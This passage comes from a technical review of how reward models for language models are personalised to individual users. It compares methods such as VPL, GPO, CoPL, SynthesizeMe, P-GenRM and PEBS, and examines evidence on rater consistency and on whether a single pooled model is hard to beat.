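The first term is the usual log-probability of the person's choice, averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second is a penalty for how far q departs from the prior p, the distribution the encoder would use for someone who had made no comparisons. If z is one number and the prior is a standard bell curve, the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), where μ is the mean of q and s² its variance. The penalty is 0 for a user whom the encoder leaves at mean 0 and variance 1, and 0.82 for a user it places at mean 1 with a variance of 0.25. The encoder therefore learns to describe a person in detail only when the detail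 raises the first term by more than it raises the penalty.

This protects against reading too much into a few choices, but it can also make the model miss real differences between people. Lee and colleagues note that when feedback is sparse, VPL can suffer posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives everyone nearly the same description. If three comparisons barely improve the predictions, the training loss is lowest when the model ignores them, and it then acts like a pooled model, which makes the same predictions for everyone.

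Poddar and colleagues give the encoder more training examples by repeating each comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices. In their language experiments, these samples contained two to eight comparisons and came from a small pool of pairs, 100 for one language model and 16 for another. They liken the pool to a fixed set of survey questions and name it as a limitation. With only 16 possible questions, an encoder can learn what each answer implies about a person without learning to interpret comparisons in general. A chatbot that learns from ordinary conversations would need that general ability.

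VPL outputs a variance as well as a mean for z, so it can also select the set of pairs to ask about whose answers would reveal most about z. In a simulated task where a robot had to find out where its user wanted it to go, questions selected this way gave the same performance as twice as many random ones.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces GPO, a method that predicts preferences directly from examples, without using a hidden description. GPO trains a separate small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. Each training step picks one group of people and randomly splits its recorded preferences into context and targets. The transformer receives the context examples with their preference scores and the targets with zeros in place of the scores, and it predicts the missing scores. The context ranges from a single example to all but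 one, so the same network learns to handle newcomers who supply a little data or a lot.

A transformer normally receives the position of each item in a sequence. Zhao and colleagues leave this out, so the order in which a person made their choices has no effect. They also let each target draw only on the context, not on the other targets.

Zhao and colleagues treat an individual as a kind of group, but most of the groups in their experiments contained many people. These groups were 22 demographic groups in the United States and the populations of 14 countries. The preferences were the shares of each group that gave each answer to a survey question. The method also applies to pairwise comparisons, but a group's average opinion is a more stable target for prediction than one person's choice between two answers.

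### Tracking uncertainty about the user

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation, which places a new person among landmarks for the shared features, also uses an encoder. For each comparison, the encoder receives the average of the two answers' embeddings, which reflects the topic, and their difference, which reflects the direction of the choice.

VPL's usual penalty pulls every user towards one central point. Lee and colleagues instead pull users towards the landmarks, so someone with little data tends to end up near a common pattern of taste rather than at an average that may suit nobody. Accuracy fell on all three of their datasets when they removed this change.

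Users and landmarks each have a position and a width, and the distance between them depends on both. A user's width represents uncertainty. Suppose a newcomer has a width of 1 and a position 2 units from each of two landmarks, whose widths are 0.2 and 1. The squared distances are 2² + 0.8² = 4.64 and 2² + 0² = 4. With the simplest settings, the newcomer's weights on the two landmarks' features are 35% and 65%. An uncertain newcomer therefore has more weight on the wider landmark's feature, which can come to suit people with vague or mixed tastes.

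Lee and colleagues want a person whose choices conflict to get a wider estimate than one whose choices agree, but their formula for combining comparisons uses only the variance that the encoder gives to each comparison on its own. If two comparisons with variance 1 place someone at −3 and 3, the combined estimate is 0 with variance 0.5, the same as if both had placed the person at 0. Conflicting choices therefore do not widen the estimate unless the encoder already gave the individual comparisons high variance.

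### Training the starting point

In Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues learn the starting weights from other people. Fitting the newcomer's three choices in full gave weights of 0.347 for detail and −0.347 for cheerfulness. Suppose that most training users liked both qualities and the learned starting weights are 0.6 and 0.2. One gradient step of size 0.5 on the three comparisons moves the weights to 0.53 and −0.10. The weights now reflect a slight dislike of cheerfulness, while the weight on detail stays close to the typical user's.

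How much the model adapts to each person depends on the size of the gradient step. Cai and colleagues take a single step for each new user, with learning rates of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit TL;DR. At those rates, the weights hardly change unless the features take very large values. Most new users would then get nearly the same model, and much of the method's accuracy would come from its shared features and starting weights.

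Training uses 10% of each user's comparisons for the step and the other 90% to judge the result. The extra emphasis on badly predicted users comes from multiplying each user's loss by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \tau}{0.5}\right)$$

where L is the user's loss after the step and τ is a threshold that about half the users in a training batch exceed. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold counts at 73%, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it counts at 27%. A high loss can mean that someone has unusual tastes, which the model should learn, or that they choose inconsistently, which it cannot learn. The formula treats both in the same way.

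### Borrowing from like-minded users

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses other people's choices more directly. It builds a graph that links users to the answers they chose or rejected, with a different type of link for each. Training passes information along these links in rounds, so that a user's embedding draws on the answers they judged and an answer's embedding draws on the users who judged it. After several rounds, two users who never judged the same answer can affect each other's embeddings through other users who judged answers in common with both.

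These indirect connections matter when data are sparse. In one of their simulations, 10,000 users each judge 8 pairs from a set of 25,993, so each pair gets about three judgements on average. Most users share no pair with most other users.

The graph cannot score new text, so Choi and colleagues also train a language model that can. They add one shared set of extra parameters to the model and several alternative sets, and the user's embedding determines which alternative the model uses. Data from users with conflicting tastes can therefore train different parameters.

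For a newcomer, the software finds neighbours, who are users from the training data who liked some of the same answers. It then calculates how probable the newcomer's choices would be under each neighbour's tastes. Suppose the neighbours are Ana and Ben. With Ana's tastes, the newcomer's three choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. With Ben's, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.12. The newcomer's embedding becomes a mix of 74% Ana's and 26% Ben's. With the method's temperature set to 1, these are the percentages Bayes' rule would give if the newcomer had to be a copy of either Ana or Ben and both were equally likely at the start.

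The method requires no fitting, but the newcomer has to judge answers that are already in the graph. It therefore suits a questionnaire better than a live conversation, where every answer is new. Because the result is an average over neighbours, it cannot represent someone whose tastes lie outside the neighbours' range. PAL's mixtures of prototypes share this limit.

### Personas written from past choices

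A language model can also take a person's comparisons as plain text. Dong and colleagues tested a simple version that needs no training. For each new prompt, the software retrieves the three most similar prompts from the person's history and shows the model which answers the person preferred. The model then predicts which answer the person will prefer for the new prompt.

The difficulty is that a choice comes without a reason. The person may have preferred an answer for its content or for its presentation, and the comparison doesn't show which. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Their method, SynthesizeMe, guesses at reasons and tests the guesses against choices that the person has already made. Users typically supply between 5 and 15 comparisons, which the software divides into a training part and a validation part:

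1. For pairs in the training part, a language model that has no information about the user explains which answer the user might prefer, and predicts the choice. The software keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It makes ten attempts with different random subsets and keeps the attempt that best predicts the validation part.
2. In a single call, the language model turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short written profile of the user.
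3. The software repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, again ten times, to find the past comparisons that help most. The persona and these comparisons become the user's permanent prompt.

The language model and the instruction for writing personas are the same for all users. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to refine that instruction on PRISM users, then reused it unchanged on Chatbot Arena.

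Testing the guesses is sensible, but the test is weak with so few comparisons. A wrong explanation leads to the correct choice about half the time. If the validation part has three comparisons, a set of explanations that predicts at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Across ten such attempts, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, so the winning persona may have been selected by chance.

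It is also unclear how much the persona adds to the examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding the persona to the selected comparisons did not improve accuracy on Chatbot Arena and made little difference on PRISM. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding personas written with the refined instruction raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 55% to 62%. Perhaps the larger model could draw the same conclusions from the examples without a persona.

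### Rubrics written for each prompt

A persona of this kind stays the same whatever the user asks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, object that one person may want brevity while driving and expressiveness in a casual chat. For each new prompt, their model therefore writes a persona suited to the situation and a rubric of weighted criteria, then scores the answers against the rubric.

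Zhang and colleagues train the model in three stages. First, they prompt OpenAI's o3 model to write evaluations of this kind, filter them, and train a smaller model to imitate those that remain. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which an evaluation earns 1 point if it gives the chosen answer the higher score, and up to 0.5 for covering preferences that the user stated or that the researchers generated. An evaluation that favours the chosen answer and covers 60% of these preferences earns 1.3 points, while one that favours the wrong answer but covers all of them earns 0.5. The last stage gradually adds more difficult cases and drops the points for coverage. Stated preferences guide the training, but a new user doesn't have to supply any.

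A single rubric may rest on a bad guess, so the model can write several for the same prompt and average their scores. It can also borrow. Zhang and colleagues group the written preference analyses of past users around 50 prototypes. The software assigns the current user to the nearest prototype, finds the most similar users there, and has the model score the answers as those users would. With m rubrics for the person and n for similar users, an answer's final score is

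$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}$$

The method gives the similar users together as much weight as the person, however long the person's own history is. If answers A and B average 7 and 6 on the person's rubrics, and 5 and 7 on the similar users' rubrics, their totals are 12 and 13. The method therefore predicts that the person prefers B, although their own rubrics favour A. Equal weighting may help someone with three comparisons, but it makes less sense for someone with fifty.

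Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that borrowing rubrics from similar users helps only in moderation. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 76% with 16 rubrics for the person and 8 for similar users. It fell to 73% when the number of similar users was raised to 16, and was 67% with 8 similar users and no rubric for the person.

### What each newcomer requires

The methods differ in how much they do when a person arrives and how much they leave for each later prediction.

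| Method | Shared by all users | Specific to the person | When a newcomer arrives | Main cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID embedding | Reward model | Embedding | A generic embedding stands in | One stored embedding |
| VPL | Encoder and reward network | Hidden description with variances | One pass through the encoder | Embedding the comparisons once |
| GPO | Transformer | The comparisons | The comparisons become input | Processing the comparisons with each prediction |
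| Variational reward factorisation | Encoder, landmarks and features | Position and width, which give the weights | One pass through the encoder | Embedding the comparisons once |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Features and starting weights | Two weights | One fitting step | Two stored numbers |
| CoPL | Graph and language model | Embedding | The software averages like-minded users' embeddings | Judging answers already in the graph |
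| SynthesizeMe | Language model and persona-writing instruction | Persona and selected comparisons | Twenty attempts at explaining and checking choices | Many model calls at the start, then a long prompt each time |
| P-GenRM | Trained language model and 50 prototypes | Comparison history, and a rubric for each prompt | The software finds the nearest prototype | Up to 24 written evaluations per judgement in the best setting |

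### Disputes with the weighted-features view

A model that learns in advance how to interpret people's choices is less likely to overfit a newcomer's examples, but it can overfit the training users instead. Each training user gives an encoder only one example of how a person's choices relate to each other, however many comparisons that user made. PRISM supplies fewer than a thousand such examples. The encoder may misjudge someone unlike any of the training users, and more comparisons from that person may not correct the mistake. Weights fitted to the newcomer's own comparisons predict less well at first, but approach the best accuracy the features allow as comparisons accumulate. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, LoRe improved noticeably only when newcomers supplied more examples, while GPO and VPL did better with few.

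Cai and colleagues also see a weakness in methods that rely on the input alone. The network's parameters are the same for everyone, so if a person's few comparisons don't distinguish them from others, the model can only treat them as a member of a rough type.

A fixed list of weights is a poor way to represent someone who wants detailed answers about taxes but short recipes. GPO returns to the person's comparisons for every prediction, so it can give more weight to earlier choices about taxes when the new prompt is about taxes. VPL's description of the person, z, stays fixed, but its reward network can combine z with the text in complicated ways. One number in z could represent this whole pattern of preferences if enough training users shared it. P-GenRM can write a new criterion for a situation that no training user faced.

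The newcomer's four choices carry the same small amount of information whichever model is used, so a more flexible model has to fill in the rest from its training. An encoder relies on patterns among the training users, and a language model relies on what its training text implied about people. If those patterns don't hold for the newcomer, a more flexible model can be wrong in more ways.

A persona is written in ordinary language, so the user could read and correct it. Nobody can tell what a person likes from a VPL description, and learned reward features have no names. A persona also works with more than one language model. Ryan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini predicted choices better with prompts that a 3-billion-parameter model had produced. But a readable profile can still be wrong about why the person chose as they did, and anyone else who obtains it can read it too.

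Lee and colleagues measured how long each method takes to estimate a new user's weights once the language model has processed the comparisons. Their encoder took 0.6 milliseconds and VPL took 0.2, while PAL, LoRe and PReF took between 83 and 114. For a million users, their encoder would need about ten minutes and the three slower methods 23 to 32 hours. But a tenth of a second per person is hardly an obstacle. Nor is storage, since ten weights for each of a million people take up about 40 megabytes.

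Written profiles take far more computation. If a user has ten comparisons and SynthesizeMe keeps three for validation, its twenty attempts need 60 model calls for the validation predictions alone. Cai and colleagues found the method so slow that they tested it on only a quarter of each user's test comparisons. P-GenRM repeats most of its work for every prompt. Its evaluations can run in parallel, and Zhang and colleagues report only a limited increase in waiting time. However, each evaluation still uses computing power.

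The difference in computation grows when a developer uses the scores to choose or train a chatbot's answers. A reward-feature model computes an answer's features once, then scores the answer for each user with a short sum. P-GenRM has to generate new evaluations for each person and each set of answers. Zhang and colleagues used it to train language models, so this is feasible at the scale of their experiments, but a service with millions of users would need separate evaluations for each of them.

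## The view that one model for everyone is hard to beat

Personalising a reward model through weights, hidden descriptions or written profiles helps only if a newcomer's tastes differ from other people's and are stable enough to predict the next choice. Sceptics doubt both conditions. If most people prefer the same answers, a pooled reward model already predicts their choices, and a personalised one can do worse because it has more to estimate. And if a person's choices between similar answers are close to coin flips, no model can predict them much better than chance.

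A pooled model can also account for some differences between people through their prompts because, as *PRISM-X* points out, different people ask about different things. If people who ask about medication tend to want caution and people who ask for limericks tend to want jokes, a pooled model can learn both preferences without knowing who is asking. This may be one reason the 530 participants in that experiment only slightly preferred a language model fine-tuned to them individually over one fine-tuned on everybody's choices.

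### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues use "room for personalisation" to mean the most that personalisation could add, which is the gap between the accuracy of the best pooled model and a ceiling set by how consistently each person chooses. In the earlier example of two groups, the pooled model was right 62% of the time and a model with full knowledge of the person was right 86% of the time, so the room was 24 percentage points.

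Disagreement between people doesn't show that a personalised model could predict their preferences better than one model for everyone. Suppose everyone picks answer A over answer B with probability 0.6. Two people who judge the pair will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but one person who judges it twice will also agree with themselves only 52% of the time. Everyone in this example has the same tastes, so personalising the model can't improve its predictions.

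Now suppose that 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. Two people still agree 52% of the time, but a pooled model is right 60% of the time and a perfect personalised model 100%, so personalisation can improve accuracy by up to 40 points. A dataset with one judgement per person and pair can't distinguish these two populations. Telling them apart requires measuring self-consistency, which is how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

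### From self-consistency to a ceiling

Suppose a person picks their favoured answer with probability m on every pair, and doesn't remember their first choice when they see a pair again. They make the same choice twice with probability m² + (1 − m)². If they repeat 80% of their choices, then

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.8 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

A perfect model of this person would always predict the answer they favour, and would be right 89% of the time. So a model can predict a person's choices better than their own earlier choices do. This is because an uncharacteristic choice on either occasion can make the person's two choices differ, while the model is wrong only when the choice it is predicting is uncharacteristic.

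The 89% figure assumes that every pair is equally uncertain. If the person is instead sure about 60% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest, they still repeat 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of their choices, but the best possible model is also right only 80% of the time. These two cases are the extremes, so for a repeat rate c, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between c and (1 + √(2c − 1))/2.

| Choices repeated | Ceiling if the person is sure of some pairs and flips a coin on the rest | Ceiling if every pair is equally uncertain |
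|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 74% | 74% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Real people are probably somewhere in between, since some pairs are closer than others. To narrow the range, experimenters would have to show people each pair three or more times and measure how much their uncertainty varies from pair to pair.

### How often people repeat their choices

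Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements, so they assumed, by analogy with psychological questionnaires, that human consistency is at most about 0.9. If people gave the same answer 90% of the time when asked again, the ceiling on prediction accuracy would be between 90% and 95%.

A more recent direct measurement is much lower. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the person and one without. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

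A repeat rate of 68% implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%, but the sample is small, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", as they did for 18% of pairs in the main study, and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. They might have looked more consistent if they had been forced to choose.

The same researchers trained a reward model that gives 12 features of a comparison the same weights for everybody. On pairs where people had called one answer much better, it predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it was not trained on. Always picking the answer written without the stored facts would have been right 55% of the time. Personalisation could add at most about one point to the shared model's accuracy if the ceiling for these pairs is 74%, or about 12 points if it is 85%. The model does use personal information,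 because three of its features concern the stored facts, but it doesn't use the person's earlier choices. Without those three features, its accuracy was 67%.

In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which nineteen computer scientists chose which steps an AI research assistant should take when writing a report, such as adding a section on datasets. When users made their selections again, they changed some of them because their goals had changed. Balepur and colleagues conclude that some users' preferences are inherently unpredictable. That limits how accurately any model can predict them, but it doesn't favour a pooled model. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted selections much better when given examples of the person's own past selections than when given examples from all the users.

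The evidence for PRISM comes from scores given to single answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a participant rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Someone's scores may change without changing which answer they prefer, since a person who feels generous one day may score both answers higher. Ghafouri and colleagues still argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising anything.

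They also give a reason not to trust pooling people's judgements too much: errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

People may also be least consistent on the questions that divide them, which is where personalisation could help most. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered the same moral questions repeatedly, and only 5 of 52 gave stable answers to all of them. Answers were less stable on controversial scenarios than on uncontroversial ones. If choices between AI answers follow the same pattern, each person's choices are hardest to predict on the pairs that divide people.

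### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues found that the value of personalisation depends heavily on the dataset. They tested eight methods on people whose comparisons were in the training data. Most of the methods were built on Llama 2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. The table gives average accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
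|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User ID in front of the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Learned embedding for each user ID | 88% | 68% | 86% |

On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human raters, the best personalised method beats the pooled model by four points. At least one of the five workers disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, compared with 87% in PersonalLLM and 100% in P-SOUPS. Extra parameters lowered accuracy on the smaller training sets. With 1,000 training samples from TL;DR, the pooled model reached 59%, the learned embeddings 57% and the separate models 56%, all below the off-the-shelf model.

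There may be more to gain on TL;DR from a better pooled model than from a personalised one. The majority's choice matches each worker's choice 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the pooled model. Part of that gap arises because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five workers chose at random, the majority would still match each of them 69% of the time. But even 81% is well above that, so the workers do share preferences that the pooled model hasn't learned.

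In P-SOUPS, by contrast, users disagree by design, and Dong and colleagues treat their choices as perfectly consistent, so the room for personalisation is close to its maximum. Learned embeddings beat the pooled model by 37 points.

An average can also hide users whose preferences the pooled model predicts badly. For the PersonalLLM user who disagrees with the majority on two pairs in three, the pooled model was right 35% of the time, while a separate model reached 71% and GPO 81%. The learned embeddings had the best average but reached only 57% for this user, less than the 65% that reversing the pooled model's predictions would have achieved. Like the pooled model, VPL scored 35%, and its accuracy for each of the eight users matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point. That would happen if its encoder gave everybody the same description.

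Dong and colleagues gave some of the methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user. GPO, which is designed for small samples, reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, which matches a separate model trained on the user's full data. The pooled model scored 74%, and simpler attempts at personalisation gained almost nothing over it. Continuing to train it on the new user's comparisons lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%, and using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. The new users were simulated and never contradicted themselves, so 30 of their comparisons are far more informative than 30 from a person would be.

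Dong and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a reward model to individual users lowered its performance by up to 20% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer safe and correctly reasoned answers. They call this a "personalization tax". With separate models fine-tuned on P-SOUPS, accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on the safety questions and from 84% to 77% on the reasoning questions. With TL;DR, it barely changed.

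Their full results don't support blaming personalisation for this drop, because the pooled model fell further than the separate models did. When trained on P-SOUPS, it fell to 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning. On PersonalLLM, it reached 83% on safety, against 88% for the separate models. Fine-tuning on these artificial preferences seems to lower scores with or without personalisation. The effect may be worse for a pooled model because its training labels contradict each other.

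### Correcting each person's scale

A developer who accepts the sceptical view could keep the pooled model and correct only for how each person uses the rating scale. Some people rarely give less than 70 out of 100, while others spread their scores widely. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from a pooled reward model, which is right 64% of the time on held-out PRISM participants, and fits a straight line for each rater:

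$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \times \text{reward} + \beta_j$$

The slope α is how many points a unit of reward is worth to rater j, and the offset β is the score that they give to an answer with a reward of zero. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS shrinks each estimate towards the average rater's. For the offset,

$$\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\beta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

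where τ² is how much offsets really vary between people and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. Suppose the average offset is 60, a newcomer's five ratings suggest 80, and τ² and V are both 100. Then ω is 0.5 and PEBS uses an offset of 70. With 20 ratings, V falls to 25, ω rises to 0.8 and the offset becomes 76.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Fitting each person's line without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. The offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, which was most of the improvement. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to beat the pooled line and did worse with three. Predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters, whose real scales may have been further from the average than PEBS assumed.

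None of this changes which answer ranks first unless a person's slope is negative. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 would score them 70 and 60, and a rater with a slope of 4 and an offset of 80 would score them 88 and 84. Both prefer the first answer. Raj proves the general result and finds that accuracy on PRISM comparisons was 68.34% both with and without PEBS. Best-of-n would also pick the same answer. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope after shrinkage.

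PEBS can still make a model's confidence more realistic. It reduced the Bradley–Terry penalty on test comparisons by 5.7%, although nearly all of the gain came from a minority of raters. A developer can also change rankings indirectly by relabelling the training comparisons with the corrected scores and training a new model on them, which raised accuracy on new people in Raj's experiments. But recalibration alone can't help someone whose tastes run in a different direction from the pooled model's. It would need a negative slope to fit the PersonalLLM user who disagrees with the majority, and shrinkage pulls the slope towards a positive average.

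### Do people rank chatbots differently?

The most striking evidence against the sceptical view comes from people's votes on whole models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times and ranked 20 language models from each user's votes. They compared each ranking with the overall one using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

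They did this with two scoring systems, Bradley–Terry and Elo. The Bradley–Terry model here gives a score to each language model instead of each answer. In Elo, which comes from chess, the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

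But a ranking based on few votes would differ from the overall one even if everybody had the same preferences. The users submitted 59 prompts on average. Since each vote involves two models, 59 votes give each of the 20 models about six comparisons, and 25 votes give each model two or three. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' true Bradley–Terry scores and e the standard deviation of the errors in one user's estimates. If the user agrees completely with everyone else, the expected correlation is roughly

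$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Suppose s is 0.7, so that a model one standard deviation better than another wins 67% of the time. If votes are spread evenly over the models, the standard formula for the error gives e ≈ 0.87 with 59 votes and 1.34 with 25. The expected correlations are then 0.63 and 0.46. A few heavy users, one with 380 prompts, raise the average number of votes, so the typical user probably has fewer than 59. Noise could therefore explain most of the gap between Elo's correlation of 0.43 and a perfect 1.

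The correlation that complete agreement would produce depends on how different the models really are. With 59 votes, it would be about 0.44 if s is only 0.4, which is almost exactly the Elo result. If s is 1, it would be 0.73, and some of the gap between that and the Elo result would have to be real disagreement.

A shortage of votes can't explain the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04, because the Elo scores come from the same votes. If those votes were unrelated to the overall ranking, Elo's average correlation would be close to zero too. A problem with the fitting seems more likely than the explanation Gârbacea and colleagues suggest, which is that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. When a model has won or lost all its comparisons for a given user, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is plus or minus infinity, and the result depends on how the software handles this.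 With three comparisons against equally good opponents, a model has a 25% chance of winning all or losing all.

Gârbacea and colleagues also note that only 9.6% of users had a Bradley–Terry correlation significantly different from zero, compared with the 5% expected by chance. With 20 models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant. Someone with 25 votes who agreed completely with the overall ranking would reach that threshold only about half the time.

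A better check, which Gârbacea and colleagues do not report, would be to split each user's votes randomly into two halves and rank the models separately using each half. If a user's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from other people's votes, the user has distinctive preferences.

Even if these rankings really differ, a personalised reward model may not be needed. A programmer and a novelist may rank chatbots differently because one asks for code and the other for stories, even though they would agree on which of any two answers is better. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and writing style of a user's prompts helped to predict that user's ranking, reducing the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. The true improvement is probably smaller, because they tested only 18 users and had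 chosen the design of their networks using the same 18. A pooled reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can capture part of any real improvement without knowing who is asking.

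## Accuracy when the raters are simulated

The highest accuracies for personalised reward models come from experiments with simulated raters. The experimenter chooses each simulated rater's preferences, and so knows whether two raters voted differently because their tastes differ or because one of them chose carelessly. Nobody can check this for real people, because their true preferences are unknown.

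### Raters built from 13 features

Barreto and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments, using 13 text features. Some can be computed from the raw characters alone, such as the length of the answer or its share of vowels. Others depend on grammar, such as the share of verbs. The hardest depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are antonyms of words in the prompt.

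By default, each simulated rater has a 70% chance of liking each of 13 features and otherwise dislikes it. Sixty such raters labelled the 60,829 training pairs. The reward-feature model, built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, learned 32 features of its own from the raters' choices, without being given the original 13.

The experimenters then used the same coin flip to create 500 held-out users. Each user supplied some comparisons for the model to adapt to, and the model then predicted about 100 of that user's choices on new prompts.

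| Adaptation comparisons | Accuracy on held-out users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 70 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

A pooled model, which needs no data from the new rater, scored 63%. The personalised model did worse than this when it had five or fewer comparisons from that rater. Barreto and colleagues point out that many combinations of 13 tastes can explain the same few choices. Starting from typical weights, as Cai and colleagues do, might have helped, since most of these raters like most of the features.

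The pooled model's 63% is close to the best that any pooled model could achieve here. Suppose that the differences between two answers on the 13 features are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. The best pooled strategy is then to predict as if everybody liked everything. For a rater who likes a features and dislikes b, the correlation between the pooled model's score gap and the rater's own is ρ = (a − b)/13, and the two gaps favour the same answer with probability

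$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

With a 70% chance of liking each feature, ρ averages 0.4, which gives 63%.

A perfect personalised model would score 100%, because these raters always choose the answer with the higher total. With 90 comparisons, the reward-feature model gained 16 of the 37 percentage points available. More comparisons would probably add few of the remaining points. Ninety choices can already carry far more information than the thirteen yes-or-no facts that completely describe a rater. Accuracy also rose by only about two points between 30 and 90 comparisons, although the figure for 30 has a margin of eight points either way. The remaining errors more likely come from the features that the network learned.

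### Refitting the pooled model

The experimenters also compared several models that each received ten comparisons from the newcomer, alongside the pooled model.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 63% |
| Pooled model with a refitted last layer | 63% |
| Non-linear model, three hidden layers | 55% |
| Non-linear model, five hidden layers | 52% |
| Reward-feature model | 71% |

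The refitted pooled model is the most informative comparison, because it had the same data except for the rater IDs. Refitting did not improve accuracy. If the refitted model had reached 71%, developers could personalise the reward models they already have. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters do not capture how people differ. This makes sense, because a pooled model gains little from learning a feature that about as many people like as dislike.

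Some of the eight-point difference may also come from the number of weights fitted per person. The refitted layer has 1,024 and the reward-feature model has 32, so the refitted layer can overfit to ten comparisons much more easily. An experimenter could separate this explanation from the first by compressing the pooled model's 1,024 numbers to 32 before refitting.

The non-linear models keep the language model frozen and put a small network between it and the personal weights. The experimenters suspected that ten comparisons were too few for so many parameters, so they repeated the test with 100. Accuracy rose only to 57% and 56%, still below the pooled model's.

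Barreto and colleagues also compared their reward-feature model with VPL on UF-P-4, the older relabelling with four raters. With two to eight adaptation comparisons, their model averaged 61.6% accuracy, close to the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL. The two test procedures differed slightly and neither included held-out users, so the comparison shows only that the simpler model can match VPL on raters seen in training.

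### More raters and more disagreement

Accuracy on held-out users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100, as Barreto and colleagues' theory predicts. Accuracy on the training raters tended to fall because the same network had to fit more people.

However, the experiment does not test the advice drawn from the theory on how to use a fixed budget of labels. The experimenters kept the number of choices per rater constant by training for longer when there were more raters, so the model with 100 raters learned from about five times as many labels as the model with 20.

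The researchers varied disagreement by changing the probability that a rater likes each feature. When a rater is as likely to dislike a feature as to like it, the population has no common taste, and the formula above gives a pooled model an average accuracy of 50%. In the experiments, the pooled model lost accuracy as disagreement grew, while the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly changed if it had at least 32 features. When raters have a 90% chance of liking each feature, the formula gives a pooled model 80% accuracy, more than the reward-feature model achieved with 90 comparisons in the default setting. Personalisation would add little in a population that agrees this much.

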